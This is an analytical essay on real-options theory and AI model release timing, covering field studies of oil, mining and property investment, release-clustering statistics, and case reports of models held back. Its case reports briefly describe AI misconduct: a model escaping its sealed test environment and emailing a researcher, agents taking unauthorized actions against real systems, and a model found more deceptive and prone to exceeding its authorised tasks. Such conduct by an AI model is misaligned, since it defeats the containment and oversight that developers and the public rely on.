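Companies have more at stake and more experience than students. An oil company in Texas has to pay for a well before it knows what the oil will sell for, and it can't get the money back. *The Effect of Uncertainty on Investment* (Kellogg, 2010) examined 1,150 wells drilled in old oil fields between 1993 and 2003, along with 6,637 fields where nobody drilled. Each field had only one operator, so rivalry did not affect decisions to drill. Kellogg measured uncertainty from the prices of options on oil futures, which reflect how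 much traders expect the oil price to move.

When expected volatility rose by one percentage point, companies became 3.1% less likely to drill, while a $1 rise in the expected price of a barrel made them 4.1% more likely to. Kellogg then measured their response to volatility on a scale where 0 means ignoring changes in volatility and 1 means the optimal response under real options theory. The estimate was 1.04, with a standard error of 0.06.

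In one of Kellogg's examples, a well that should produce 17,000 barrels costs $412,585 to drill, and oil is expected to sell for $30 a barrel. Drilling now would earn $97,414 on average, but if the oil price is highly volatile, the right to drill later is worth $148,000, so the company would do better to wait. Kellogg thinks the companies in the sample probably used rules of thumb that came close to the right answer, since most were small and the median company drilled only one well.

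Much of this result depends on 1998, when the oil price crashed and volatility jumped. The price soon recovered, but volatility stayed high and drilling stayed low. When Kellogg allowed for a lasting change in drilling from some other cause in July 1998, the simple relationship between volatility and drilling was no longer statistically significant. The best estimate in the full model stayed close to 1, but a value of 0.42 fitted the data almost as well. Kellogg checked whether companies had run short of engineers and geologists, and found that employment had passed its 1998 level by 2001.

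The estimate also depends on how uncertainty is measured. When Kellogg used past swings in the oil price instead of options prices, the estimate fell to 0.29 and was not statistically significant. Nobody trades options on the value of an unreleased AI model, so a similar study of AI would have to use a cruder measure and could easily miss a real effect.

Gold mines give weaker support. *When are real options exercised?* (Moel and Tufano, 1999) followed 285 North American mines from 1988 to 1997. An owner can close a mine when gold is cheap and reopen it later, but both steps cost money. The theory therefore predicts that owners will tend to leave a mine as it is, especially when the gold price is volatile. Owners did tend to leave mines as they were, and a typical mine that was open one year had a 91.5% chance of being open the next, compared with 16% for a closed mine.

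But volatility made little difference. An increase of one standard deviation in volatility raised an open mine's chance of staying open from 91.5% to 94%. The effect on closed mines was in the predicted direction but not statistically significant, which is unsurprising because the sample contained only ten reopenings for economic reasons.

The owner's other businesses mattered at least as much. When a company's other mines had costs one standard deviation above average, an open mine's chance of staying open fell from 96.2% to 92.6%. The effect was the same whether or not the other mines were nearby, so shared equipment probably wasn't the reason. Moel and Tufano suspect the cause was how these companies allocated money internally. This fits Adner and Levinthal's argument that companies don't judge each project purely on its merits. An AI developer with a profitable cloud or advertising business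 might time its releases differently from one that sells only models.

Uncertainty sometimes encourages investment instead of delaying it. Marmer and Slade (2018) studied decisions to open copper mines and found that greater uncertainty lowered the price at which many mines went ahead, possibly because a mine takes years to build and a company that waits for high prices may be too late to benefit from them. If so, uncertainty might lead an AI developer to start training a model early but still hold back the finished product.

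### Competition among Vancouver's builders

Property developers face both uncertainty and rivals. Bulan, Mayer and Somerville (2009), in *Irreversible investment, real options, and competition*, studied 1,214 condominium projects in Vancouver between 1979 and 1998. When the volatility of local condominium prices rose by one standard deviation, the chance that a developer would start building in a given month fell by 13%. A 9% drop in prices would have had about the same effect.

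Developers who dislike risk would also build less when prices are volatile, so that result alone doesn't show that they valued the option to wait. Bulan and colleagues therefore looked at competition. If waiting is valuable because the developer can build later on better terms, rivals should reduce that value by building first. If developers only disliked risk, rivals would have no obvious reason to matter in this way. For the 5% of projects with the most potential competitors nearby, volatility specific to the local market had almost no effect on timing.

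This is the field evidence closest to the preemption experiment's result, but it has weaknesses. The sample includes only sites where somebody eventually built, so it omits developers who waited and then gave up. The measure of competition counts projects that later went up nearby, so a high count may partly reflect a neighborhood that was about to become popular. The researchers also had to estimate when construction began by subtracting a year from a date near its completion.

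Construction in Vancouver came in bursts that peaked in 1982, 1986, 1991 and 1996. Three of these peaks came a year or two after a run-up in prices, which suggests that developers were responding to the same demand. Grenadier's theory of development cascades predicts such bursts, but so does the simpler theory that developers build more when prices are high.

### Waiting for the neighbor's well

Offshore oil gives better evidence that companies wait for one another. The US government sold companies leases to look for oil in thousands of tracts in the Gulf of Mexico. A company that hadn't begun exploring within five years lost its lease. An unsuccessful well could cost millions of dollars, and only half of the explored tracts produced any revenue. Neighboring tracts often had similar geology, so a company could learn a lot by letting its neighbor drill first.

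Hendricks and Porter (1996), in *The Timing and Incidence of Exploratory Drilling on Offshore Wildcat Tracts*, treat the timing of drilling as a war of attrition, a contest in which each side wants the other to move first. To use invented numbers, suppose two neighbors each own a lease that is worth 10 if they drill now. The lease is worth 16 if its owner sees the neighbor's result first, because the owner can then avoid drilling a dry hole. Each quarter of delay costs 2% of the value.

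If both owners follow the same strategy, each has a 3.4% chance of drilling in each of the first 19 quarters, as long as the other hasn't drilled. That gives the other owner just enough chance of learning something to make up for the cost of waiting another quarter. In the 20th quarter, an owner that has learned nothing drills anyway, because the lease is about to expire. There is a 27% chance that both owners wait for almost five years and then drill in the same quarter.

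The real leases, which companies bought between 1954 and 1980, followed this pattern. The share of undrilled tracts that companies began to explore each quarter fell over most of the lease and then rose sharply in the last few quarters.

Other evidence supports the idea that companies were watching their neighbors and not just responding to the deadline, which could have produced a late rush by itself. Early in a lease, the size of a company's bid for the tract best predicted whether it would drill, but the results of nearby wells became more important later. The timing was also much the same in areas with ten or fewer tracts as in areas with more than 20. If the companies had agreed on who would drill first, they would have finished sooner in the small areas. Oil prices, adjusted for inflation, barely changed for most of the period, so companies had little reason to wait for a better price.

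Lin (2011) points out that such waiting is inefficient for society, even though each company is acting in its own interest. Companies also let 29% of the leases sold between 1954 and 1969 expire undrilled, after bidding an average of $800,000 (in 1972 dollars) for them. Many probably had good reason, because nearby wells had been disappointing.

Laboratory evidence suggests that people can play this kind of game well. In *War of Attrition*, Oprea, Wilson and Zillante (2010) ran 3,800 contests in which players chose when to leave an overcrowded market, and the players left at close to the predicted times.

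Decaire, Gilje and Taillard (2020), in *Real Option Exercise*, also found that neighboring companies' decisions were as important as volatility and similar factors in explaining when a company drilled a gas well. To check that companies were responding to one another and not to the same local conditions, the researchers used variation in neighbors' projects that arose for unrelated reasons.

These wells let researchers isolate the effect of information. According to *Strategic Learning and Corporate Investment*, one company's well materially affects the value of its neighbors' drilling rights only through what it reveals, and drilling first brings little advantage. In most industries, researchers can rarely separate the effect of learning from the wish to be first. The same problem arises in AI, because one lab's release both gives its rivals information and takes customers from them.

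### How far the results apply to AI

The number of competitors seems to matter less than how much the loser keeps. Students in the preemption experiment had only two rivals each, and that was enough to remove most of the benefit of waiting. Having only a handful of competitors therefore does not necessarily make frontier AI developers freer to wait than condominium developers in Vancouver, where an average of 58 other projects were built within two kilometers of a site over the following four years. An AI developer that releases second keeps more than those students did, but it competes for the same customers as its rivals, wherever those rivals are located.

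A larger difference is that oil doesn't go out of date, so a company that postpones a well for a year can still drill the same well. The companies Kellogg studied therefore show that firms can respond sensibly to uncertainty when they lose little by waiting, but not that a developer would hold back a model that might lose half its value in a year.

The investors in all these studies were also protecting their own earnings. A dry hole, for example, mainly hurts the company that drilled it. The evidence therefore gives no reason to expect a developer to delay a release because it could harm other people, if the developer won't have to pay for that harm.

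The offshore leases are the best comparison when labs can learn something only from a release, such as whether a new kind of agent is safe to sell. Oil companies that could learn only from drilling delayed it, and many then drilled at about the same time, when their leases were about to run out. AI developers, however, have no such deadline unless a regulator or a contract sets one.

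## What AI release dates show

Economists could study offshore oil leases because there were records of every sale and well. Nobody keeps a complete register of AI models, but developers launch them publicly. If several developers stop waiting at the same time, their launch dates should cluster.

### Records of releases

The most useful public record is the *Epoch Capabilities Index* from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI. The index combines many standard tests into one scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) has 130 points and GPT-5 (August 2025) has 150. A table that Epoch AI compiled from its data of September 1, 2026 has scores and release dates going back to early 2023. Buhai proposes testing the theory of patches and pivots with developers' release notes, which cover small updates that nobody scores, although each company decides which updates to include.

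These records omit some models, so anyone counting releases has to decide what to include. Epoch AI's table, for example, doesn't include xAI's Grok 4.1 or Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given only to selected partners by April 2026. A restricted model can still have large public effects. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that 21 organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious software vulnerabilities in June, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos.

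Dates are also uncertain. The table lists "GPT-4 Turbo (Nov 2023)" with a release date of January 25, 2024. One model can also have two names. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model, but Fable has extra safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations must apply for Mythos.

### Two Novembers

The best-known cluster came in November 2025. Qi presents it as striking confirmation that rivals release together, and describes it as four frontier models "within six days". These are the dates:

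| Model | Developer | Release date | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | OpenAI | November 13 | 149.6 |
| Grok 4.1 | xAI | November 17 | Not in the table |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | November 18 | 153.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | November 24 | 150.0 |

The Grok 4.1 date comes from Qi and the others from Epoch AI. The four launches spanned 11 days, so no six-day period contains them all. Qi's own dates for GPT-5.1, November 12 to 24, also span more than six days. Qi's earlier examples are weaker still, because GPT-4 came out in March 2023, Gemini in December 2023 and Claude 3 in March 2024.

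Only one of the four models in the November cluster improved on the best capability available to the public. Gemini 3 Pro raised the record on the index from 150.3 to 153.1. GPT-5.1 scored slightly below GPT-5, which was three months older, although the difference is well within the margin of error.

A second cluster came a year later, when three leading developers released models within nine days. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, 2026, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in the middle of the month. Google followed with Gemini 4 Neon on November 18, according to *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, by the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026).

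This time the frontier did move, though the leading model depends on the test. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that those two models are the top two on Epoch AI's index. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on a newer test of economically valuable work but found it weak at software engineering.

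### How often chance produces a cluster

Suppose five developers release 30 models a year between them, independently and at random moments. The average number of releases in a seven-day period is m = 30 × 7/365, or 0.58. The chance that a given release is followed by three or more others within seven days is

1 − e^(−m)(1 + m + m²/2)

which is about 2.1%. With 30 releases a year, this should happen about 0.6 times a year. If the developers release only 10 flagship models a year, m is 0.19 and the expected number falls to about 0.01, or one such burst a century. A third as many releases makes a burst about 60 times rarer.

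The length of the window matters almost as much:

| Window | Expected bursts per year at 30 releases | Expected bursts per year at 10 releases |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 0.6 | 0.01 |
| 11 days, the true length of the November 2025 cluster | 1.9 | 0.04 |
| 24 days | 9.5 | 0.29 |

The last row describes a real case. A book chapter called *The November Revolution* treats the same month as the turning point for AI, but uses a 24-day period starting on November 17. Someone who picks the window after seeing the dates can make ordinary releases look like a remarkable cluster.

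At 10 releases a year, a cluster like that of November 2025 would be expected once in 27 years, while at 30 a year it would be routine. The higher figure is fairer because the cluster includes GPT-5.1, which scored no better than its predecessor on the index. A consistent count must therefore include the many similar updates released during the rest of the year.

The cluster also involved four different developers, while the formula counts repeat releases by the same developer. If each of the five developers releases six models a year, a launch should be followed by launches from at least three of the others within 11 days about once every two years. Such clusters are therefore uncommon but not strange, and Epoch AI's table contains another from only seven months earlier. It lists releases from Meta, xAI, OpenAI and Google between April 6 and April 17, 2025, although xAI had already opened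 its model, Grok 3, to some paying users that February.

The November 2026 releases can be compared with how often chance alone would produce a launch followed by at least two others within nine days. This would happen about five times a year if there were 30 releases a year, and about once every four years if there were 10.

Real rates from Epoch AI's table can replace the assumed ones. The next table covers OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and Meta in the year to August 13, 2026. A burst is a release followed by three or more others within seven days.

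| What counts as a release | Number in the year | Bursts expected by chance | Actual bursts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every model | 43 | 2.2 | 3 |
| Every launch (one developer's models on one day count once) | 36 | 1.2 | 0 |
| Launches that beat the developer's own best score | 20 | 0.14 | 0 |
| Launches that set a record for the whole index | 7 | Under 0.01 | 0 |

The three bursts in the top row appear only because OpenAI launched several models on the same day, such as the three versions of GPT-5.6 on July 9, 2026. When same-day models count as one launch, the bursts disappear, even with Grok 4.1 added. This record doesn't support the idea that releases are more bunched than they would be by chance, though a year is too short to show that they are less bunched.

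### What a proper test would need

Before looking at the dates, a researcher should decide what counts as a release, which developers to include, and which date to use when a model is released in stages. Excluding repeat launches by one company also helps, since the question is whether rivals release together.

The researcher could then use a scan statistic, which is the largest number of releases in any window of a fixed length, such as a week. The researcher would compare this maximum with the maxima from thousands of simulated histories. Because the comparison uses the busiest window from every simulated history too, it corrects for picking out the most impressive cluster afterwards. Testing several window lengths requires a further correction.

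The simulated histories have to reproduce ordinary habits, such as launching on certain weekdays. If they scatter releases evenly over the year, those habits will look like strategy. Rivals launched models on the same day three times in the year to August 2026: OpenAI and Anthropic on February 5, Anthropic and xAI on February 17, and OpenAI and Meta on July 9. If all days were equally likely, we would expect about 1.4 such coincidences by chance. But 25 of the 36 launches were on a Tuesday or a Thursday, and none was at a weekend. Given that mix of weekdays, we would expect about 2.7, so three is not unusual.

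Holidays have a similar effect. Epoch AI's table shows no releases from the five developers between December 17, 2025 and February 5, 2026, and then five launches in 15 days. Much of this apparent wait and burst is probably due to holidays, since there were also gaps of five to six weeks from mid-December in the two previous winters. But holidays don't explain why the latest gap lasted into February.

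Conferences also produce clusters. In every year from 2023 to 2026, the table lists a Google release between May 14 and May 20, around the time of the company's annual developer conference.

A test must also allow for growth in the release rate. The five developers made 17 launches in the year to August 13, 2024, 33 the next year and 36 the year after. Chance alone would produce a seven-day burst of four launches about once in 13 years at the first year's rate, but more than once a year at the latest rate. Clusters should therefore be more common now than in 2023, even if developers pay no attention to each other. The rate may still be rising, since Gemini 4 Neon was Google's fourth model in seven weeks.

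A researcher can handle most of this by shifting each developer's entire sequence of launches by its own random number of whole weeks. The simulated histories then preserve each company's rhythm and usual launch days but break any link between companies. Shifting by only a few weeks would also roughly preserve the seasons. The researcher would still need several years of data, because a few dozen launches a year are too few to detect a modest tendency to release together.

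Qi supports the prediction of clustering with dated examples, but these can't replace a test of this kind. Buhai predicts a dip in technical publications before a major release. This prediction has the advantage of being unusual, since the volatility that traders expect in financial markets usually rises before a scheduled announcement. But holidays would distort a test of it as well. If developers published little in January 2026 for any reason, they would appear to have gone quiet before the launches of February 5.

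### How smoothly the public frontier has moved

The index measures how much the best public model improved. This is more relevant to forecasts of AI progress than launch dates, which don't distinguish a minor update from a breakthrough.

Reasoning models work through a problem in steps before answering. Since the first ones appeared in September 2024, the record on the index has risen by about 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year among non-reasoning models. The table lists every model that set a record on the reasoning trend up to June 2026.

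| Release date | Model | Score | Gain over previous record | Days since previous record | Distance from trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sep 12, 2024 | o1-mini | 136.6 | – | – | −0.7 |
| Dec 17, 2024 | o1 | 142.7 | 6.0 | 96 | +1.6 |
| Mar 31, 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 144.6 | 2.0 | 104 | −0.4 |
| Apr 16, 2025 | o3 | 147.1 | 2.4 | 16 | +1.4 |
| Jun 10, 2025 | o3-pro | 147.5 | 0.5 | 55 | −0.3 |
| Aug 7, 2025 | GPT-5 | 150.0 | 2.5 | 58 | −0.1 |
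| Oct 7, 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 150.3 | 0.3 | 61 | −2.2 |
| Nov 18, 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 153.1 | 2.8 | 42 | −1.0 |
| Dec 11, 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 155.1 | 2.0 | 23 | +0.1 |
| Feb 5, 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex | 156.2 | 1.2 | 56 | −0.9 |
| Mar 5, 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 158.6 | 2.3 | 28 | +0.3 |
| Apr 23, 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 3.2 | 49 | +1.6 |
| Jun 9, 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 0.8 | 47 | +0.5 |

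Every record-setting model was within 2.2 points of the trend, which is less than two months of progress. A new record came about every seven and a half weeks and raised the top score by an average of 2.2 points. If all the leading developers had released together every four months, as in the earlier example of synchronized launches, the increases would have been about 4.7 points, and only o1's was that large.

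The longest gap between records came earlier, when GPT-4 led the index for about a year after March 2023. No later model up to July 2026 led for much more than three months. The gap didn't end in a burst, since Claude 3 Opus took the lead in February 2024 by just 0.3 points and the next few records were also small improvements.

The smoothness comes partly from the method. A sequence of records can only rise, so a straight line will usually fit it fairly well. Averaging over many tests hides sudden gains in a single skill. Most scores also have a margin of error of two or three points, about as large as a typical step. The units come from a statistical model, so equal steps need not be equally useful. Hong tested six models, including the top two on the index, on real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the standard it expects of its employees.

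The frontier also depends on the kind of work. According to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, GPT-6 Astra set an overall record of 166 in September 2026 but scored 164 on software engineering, below the older Claude Fable 5.1's 167. Its release therefore didn't advance the frontier for programmers.

On November 11, 2026, Epoch AI's newsletter gave Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 174, five points above the previous record of 169, held by GPT-6 Astra. Astra had been released about nine weeks earlier, and at the trend rate, the record would have risen only about 2.5 points in that time. In the September data, only o1 raised the record by more than Fable 5.2 did.

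This is the best candidate so far for a burst in public capability, but it is one observation, and it falls just inside Epoch AI's 90% prediction interval for a record-setting model on that date, which ran from about 164 to 174. Scores also shift as Epoch AI adds data, because it estimates them all together. Astra's score rose from 166 to 169 within about two months, so comparing November scores with a trend fitted in September may exaggerate how unusual the result is.

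### Other reasons for releasing together

Even if a proper test found real clusters, developers might have reasons for releasing together that have nothing to do with waiting for information.

Labs might release models in response to a rival. Qi reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, declared a "Code Red" in December 2025 after Gemini 3 beat ChatGPT on major benchmarks, and moved people from other products to speed up the response. OpenAI launched GPT-5.2 on December 11, 23 days after Gemini 3 Pro. That is hardly long enough to train a frontier model from scratch, so OpenAI must already have done most of the work. Gemini 3's launch may have led OpenAI to end a delay it had chosen for good reason. To support this, Qi cites industry reports that employees asked for delays and managers overruled them. But OpenAI may instead have been finishing the model as fast as it could, then found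 ways to work faster.

The releases of November 2026 are equally hard to interpret. Anthropic launched Fable 5.2, and within about a week OpenAI released a model of roughly the same strength, so OpenAI's model must have been nearly ready when Fable 5.2 came out. OpenAI might have been holding it until a rival released a model, or it might have set the date months before.

Shared chip supply is another possible explanation. If several developers got new processors in the same season, the index should rise unusually fast for a few months, across several companies. The record up to June 2026 shows no clear surge, but developers install new processors gradually, which would blur any surge. A better test would need data on which processors each developer used to train each model and when they were delivered.

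Fixed dates clearly play some part in release timing, given that there are few releases in winter and Google launches every May. They can also cause delays, since a company whose model is ready in April may hold it until a May conference purely for promotion.

The remaining explanation is faster development. In April 2026, Epoch AI found evidence that the index and some other measures of capability had risen faster after the first reasoning models appeared. When each developer has something new to release more often, more launches fall close together. The launch rate doubled between 2024 and 2025, which is enough to explain why clusters seem more common, without any contact between the companies.

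Release dates alone can't distinguish between these explanations because each date depends on when the model was finished and how long the developer then waited, and outsiders rarely know either. A model released on November 18 may have been ready that week or in August. A steady series of releases doesn't show that developers release promptly either, because delaying every model by the same amount would leave the gaps between releases unchanged.

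Some developers have internal models that are more capable than the ones they sell. According to *Seth Lifland's Shortform* (Lifland, 2026), Anthropic referred in December 2026 to an internal model that scored 186.3 on the company's own capability index, compared with 179.4 for Fable 5.2. Anthropic's engineers had also used Fable 5.2 on large software projects before its launch. But a company always has a newer model in progress, and a gap like this doesn't show whether it could have released the model sooner.

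Researchers would learn more from the dates on which developers finished their models. Companies occasionally disclose something close to these dates. OpenAI, for example, was already assessing GPT-6 Astra about four weeks before its launch. With enough such dates, researchers could see whether developers stop waiting after news that settles a doubt, such as a test result or a new rule, or only after a rival's launch. They could also count abandoned models, as Adner and Levinthal suggest. Even a complete list of launches omits these models, which are the clearest cases of a developer deciding against release.

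## Case reports of models held back

A few developers have announced that they were holding a model back and explained why. Their announcements include information that launch dates don't, such as roughly when the model was ready and what the company was waiting for. But companies benefit from looking careful, so the dates they give are more trustworthy than the motives.

### Delays before 2026

| Model | Developer | Wait before full public release | What worried the developer |
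|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | OpenAI | February to November 2019 | Mass-produced fake news and spam |
| Meena and LaMDA | Google | January 2020 to March 2023 | False or offensive answers, and damage to Google's reputation |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | August 2022 to March 2023 | Harmful and false answers |
| gpt-oss | OpenAI | About three weeks in July and August 2025 | Publishing weights that it could never recall |

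GPT-2 could continue any piece of text. OpenAI published it in four sizes, smallest first, and watched how people used each one. By November it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos*, calls the delay a general precaution that was reasonable at the time because OpenAI didn't know what the model could do. The last few months of the delay achieved little, since two graduate students had published their own model, as big as the largest GPT-2, in August.

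Google had working chatbots for almost three years before OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. It released its own chatbot, Bard, to the public less than four months later. Google probably had not settled its doubts about false answers in that time, so it more plausibly acted because a rival had made further delay riskier. Google's search business also resembled the old buildings in Grenadier's property example, because a chatbot might have reduced search earnings.

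OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and spent about seven months testing and adjusting it, with help from more than 50 outside experts. Microsoft put an early version into its Bing search engine in February 2023, five weeks before the official launch. Within days, users found that the chatbot could turn hostile in long conversations, a problem that months of private testing had not prevented. Microsoft then limited the length of conversations.

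The delay of gpt-oss is the closest fit to the simple case for waiting. OpenAI could not recall the model's weights once it published them, and a test could resolve much of the uncertainty about the model's danger within weeks. OpenAI trained a copy to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, concluded that even this copy fell short of its threshold for high risk, and then published the weights.

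### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic gave its staff an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on February 24, 2026, after spending 24 hours checking that the model wouldn't damage internal systems. It had never done this with an earlier model. These details come from the system card, a safety report that Anthropic published with the model. The Next Web's *Anthropic spent six months warning the world about AI* reports that in one internal test, an early version escaped its sealed environment, reached the internet and emailed the researcher in charge.

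On April 7, Anthropic announced that it wouldn't offer the model to the public. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that the model was better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Within weeks, Anthropic had used it to find thousands of unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, which is known for its security. If attackers had gotten the model before software makers fixed the flaws, Anthropic could have shut off access but couldn't have undone any break-ins.

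Anthropic instead gave the model to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software. It promised them up to $100 million in free usage. The program, called Project Glasswing, was meant to let defenders find and repair flaws before other developers had similar models.

Anthropic knew a good deal about what Mythos Preview could do but was much less sure of its own ability to block dangerous requests. Mowshowitz draws the same contrast with GPT-2, where the fear was vague. Anthropic took the unusual approach of planning to test and improve new safeguards on a less dangerous Opus model, so that it could learn from a public release without releasing Mythos Preview.

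#### What the defenders did with the time

The May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by May 22. It also gives figures for the open-source projects that Anthropic scanned itself. Volunteers maintain much open-source software, which anyone is free to inspect and reuse.

| Serious flaws in open-source software, by May 22 | Number |
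|---|---|
| The model's own estimate of how many it had found | 6,202 |
| Flaws that people had checked, mostly at outside security firms | 1,752 |
| Checked flaws that proved real and serious | 1,094 |
| Flaws reported to the software's maintainers | 530 |
| Reported flaws that the maintainers had patched | 75 |

Maintainers had patched about 14% of the serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them, and many more flaws had yet to be checked. Anthropic expected the figure to rise, because many maintainers had received their reports only recently and some patches go unannounced. But it also accepted that a shortage of people was slowing the work. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

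The head start helped companies with their own engineers more than it helped volunteers. Mozilla, for example, fixed 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox while testing the model. Defenders could have done some of the work with public models, since business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, which was already on sale, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

Mythos Preview is still the best example of a delay that gave defenders more time. The repairs are permanent, and outside checkers confirmed that about 91% of the flaws they examined were real. The value of that time depends on how soon attackers got a comparable model. On June 2, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other companies would have one within six to 12 months, and Anthropic added about 150 organisations to the program.

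#### The release in June

Anthropic also said in that June 2 announcement that neither it nor any other developer it knew of had yet developed the safeguards needed for a general release. One week later, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public.

The company appears to have lowered its requirements between the two announcements. On June 2 it wanted safeguards that were both strong and precise, but the ones it launched on June 9 were deliberately imprecise. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Fable 5 passes risky requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to a weaker model, Opus 4.8. Dianne Penn, who leads product management for Anthropic's research, acknowledged that this would also divert some legitimate work. The company expected to correct such mistakes as testing continued after the launch.

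Anthropic stopped waiting for a precise filter and sold the model with a crude one. This is the kind of flexibility McGrath and colleagues had in mind. It is unclear why Anthropic didn't do this in April, though even the crude filter may have taken two months to build.

The public began testing Fable 5 at once, and on June 10 someone posted a technique that allegedly bypassed its safeguards. Anthropic reviewed the technique and found that it exposed only minor, known flaws, but the government order that cut off access followed two days later. The Glasswing partners would have had little reason to look for such a technique, because Anthropic had given them the model for the work that the safeguards block.

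Anthropic's ordinary customers saw a larger jump after the company held Mythos Preview back, but the public frontier did not. According to the Fable 5 system card, from Anthropic (2026), Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are two configurations of a new model, which succeeded Mythos Preview. Ordinary customers never got Mythos Preview and moved straight from Opus to Fable 5, so for them this was a bundled release. But Fable 5 raised the public record on the Epoch Capabilities Index by only 0.8 points. OpenAI had already raised it by 3.2 points with GPT-5.5 Pro, 16 days after Anthropic announced that it was holding Mythos Preview back. A developer's wait can't produce a jump in the public frontier if a rival releases similar capabilities in the meantime.

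Anthropic has since made the separation of users permanent. In October it set up three access tiers for security professionals, who can apply for models with fewer restrictions.

### Astra in August

The next major case began on August 7, when OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber abilities in Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* reports that the company paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements, moved its tests to isolated environments and began monitoring everything Astra did as an agent. OpenAI also slowed Astra's development until it had the right safeguards.

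OpenAI had committed to these steps in advance. Its preparedness framework, first published in 2023, required them for a model that might be this dangerous. Adner and Levinthal recommend this kind of commitment. Anthropic's decision on Mythos Preview, by contrast, did not stem from its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks, according to the model's system card.

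Anthropic had loosened that policy in February by dropping a pledge not to train a model without adequate safety measures. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to The Next Web. His reasoning follows the logic of preemption. Yet two months later the company held back its best model, which suggests that competition had weakened its willingness to make promises more than its willingness to delay a release.

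By delaying Astra, OpenAI established within 25 days that the model had the dangerous abilities, and it had time to measure its safeguards.

OpenAI released the model within days of getting the bad test results. In response to them, it limited the strongest cyber abilities to a small group of testers, so the tests affected the form of the release, but they may not have affected the date. OpenAI hadn't announced a launch date before August 7, so nobody outside the company knows whether, or by how much, the four weeks of extra testing delayed the launch.

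No unusual jump followed. The trend on Epoch AI's index pointed to a record of about 165 by early September, and Astra's first score was 166.

### Paused training and a shelved model

In late summer, both companies also paused work on models in development after their agents attacked or interfered with real systems. Axios's *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic briefly stopped some training and some tests of unreleased models. OpenAI had already paused some of its work. Anthropic's model had persisted in treating its environment as a simulation, according to Fortune (2026), and the company asked METR, an independent evaluator, to review the incidents.

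These pauses gave the companies time to investigate, but they came after harm had occurred. A commentator who writes as Roon welcomed them and said that next time the labs should act "proactively before there's any absurd loss of control events". Fortune reports that some people in the industry credited an open letter about pacing AI development for the pauses. The incidents explain the pauses at least as well, and neither company has shown how much they delayed a release.

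OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but decided in late September to hold it back. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (AP, 2026) describes the decision as part of a wider push to slow down until safety measures catch up. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model does what people intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do.

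OpenAI never released that version and launched GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November instead. Of these cases, this is the strongest evidence that a developer's tests involved a real decision, because the company had a planned date, got a bad result and did not go ahead.

The decision probably also cost OpenAI little. If GPT-6.1 had come out in mid-October, its successor would have replaced it about a month later, so OpenAI gave up roughly a month of sales of a slightly better model. Rapid progress normally weakens the case for waiting, but it also makes any single version easier to abandon because the next one will come soon. This is less true of a new base model that has taken a year of work.

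After this delay, OpenAI's customers got a larger step. GPT-6 Astra scored 169 on the index after Epoch AI updated its estimates, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 174, a gain of five points in about ten weeks, when the trend would have given fewer than three. Skipping a version is a simple explanation for a step of about double the size. But Anthropic had already raised the public frontier to 174 with Fable 5.2 a week earlier, so OpenAI's launch caught up with Anthropic and left the frontier about where it was.

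### Anthropic's delay before training

In the most recent case, Anthropic delayed the start of pretraining for its next frontier model by six weeks. The delay doesn't affect any model on sale, as Rojas (2026) explains in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. On November 30, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), called for laws to slow frontier AI and listed several steps that the company was taking by itself. The delay is easy to misread as a paused release because the headline of Nolan (2026), *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, refers to a release, and CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) describes the company as pausing one.

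Part of the confusion is understandable, because Amodei described other delays too:

| What Anthropic is delaying or has delayed | Length |
|---|---|
| Pretraining of its next frontier model | From November to January, at least six weeks, and longer if safety progress disappoints |
| Use of a new model in research to improve later ones | 14 days, as a trial |
| General release of some new models | Until it improves the filters that detect misuse |
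| Full internal use of one frontier model | Amodei gave no length |

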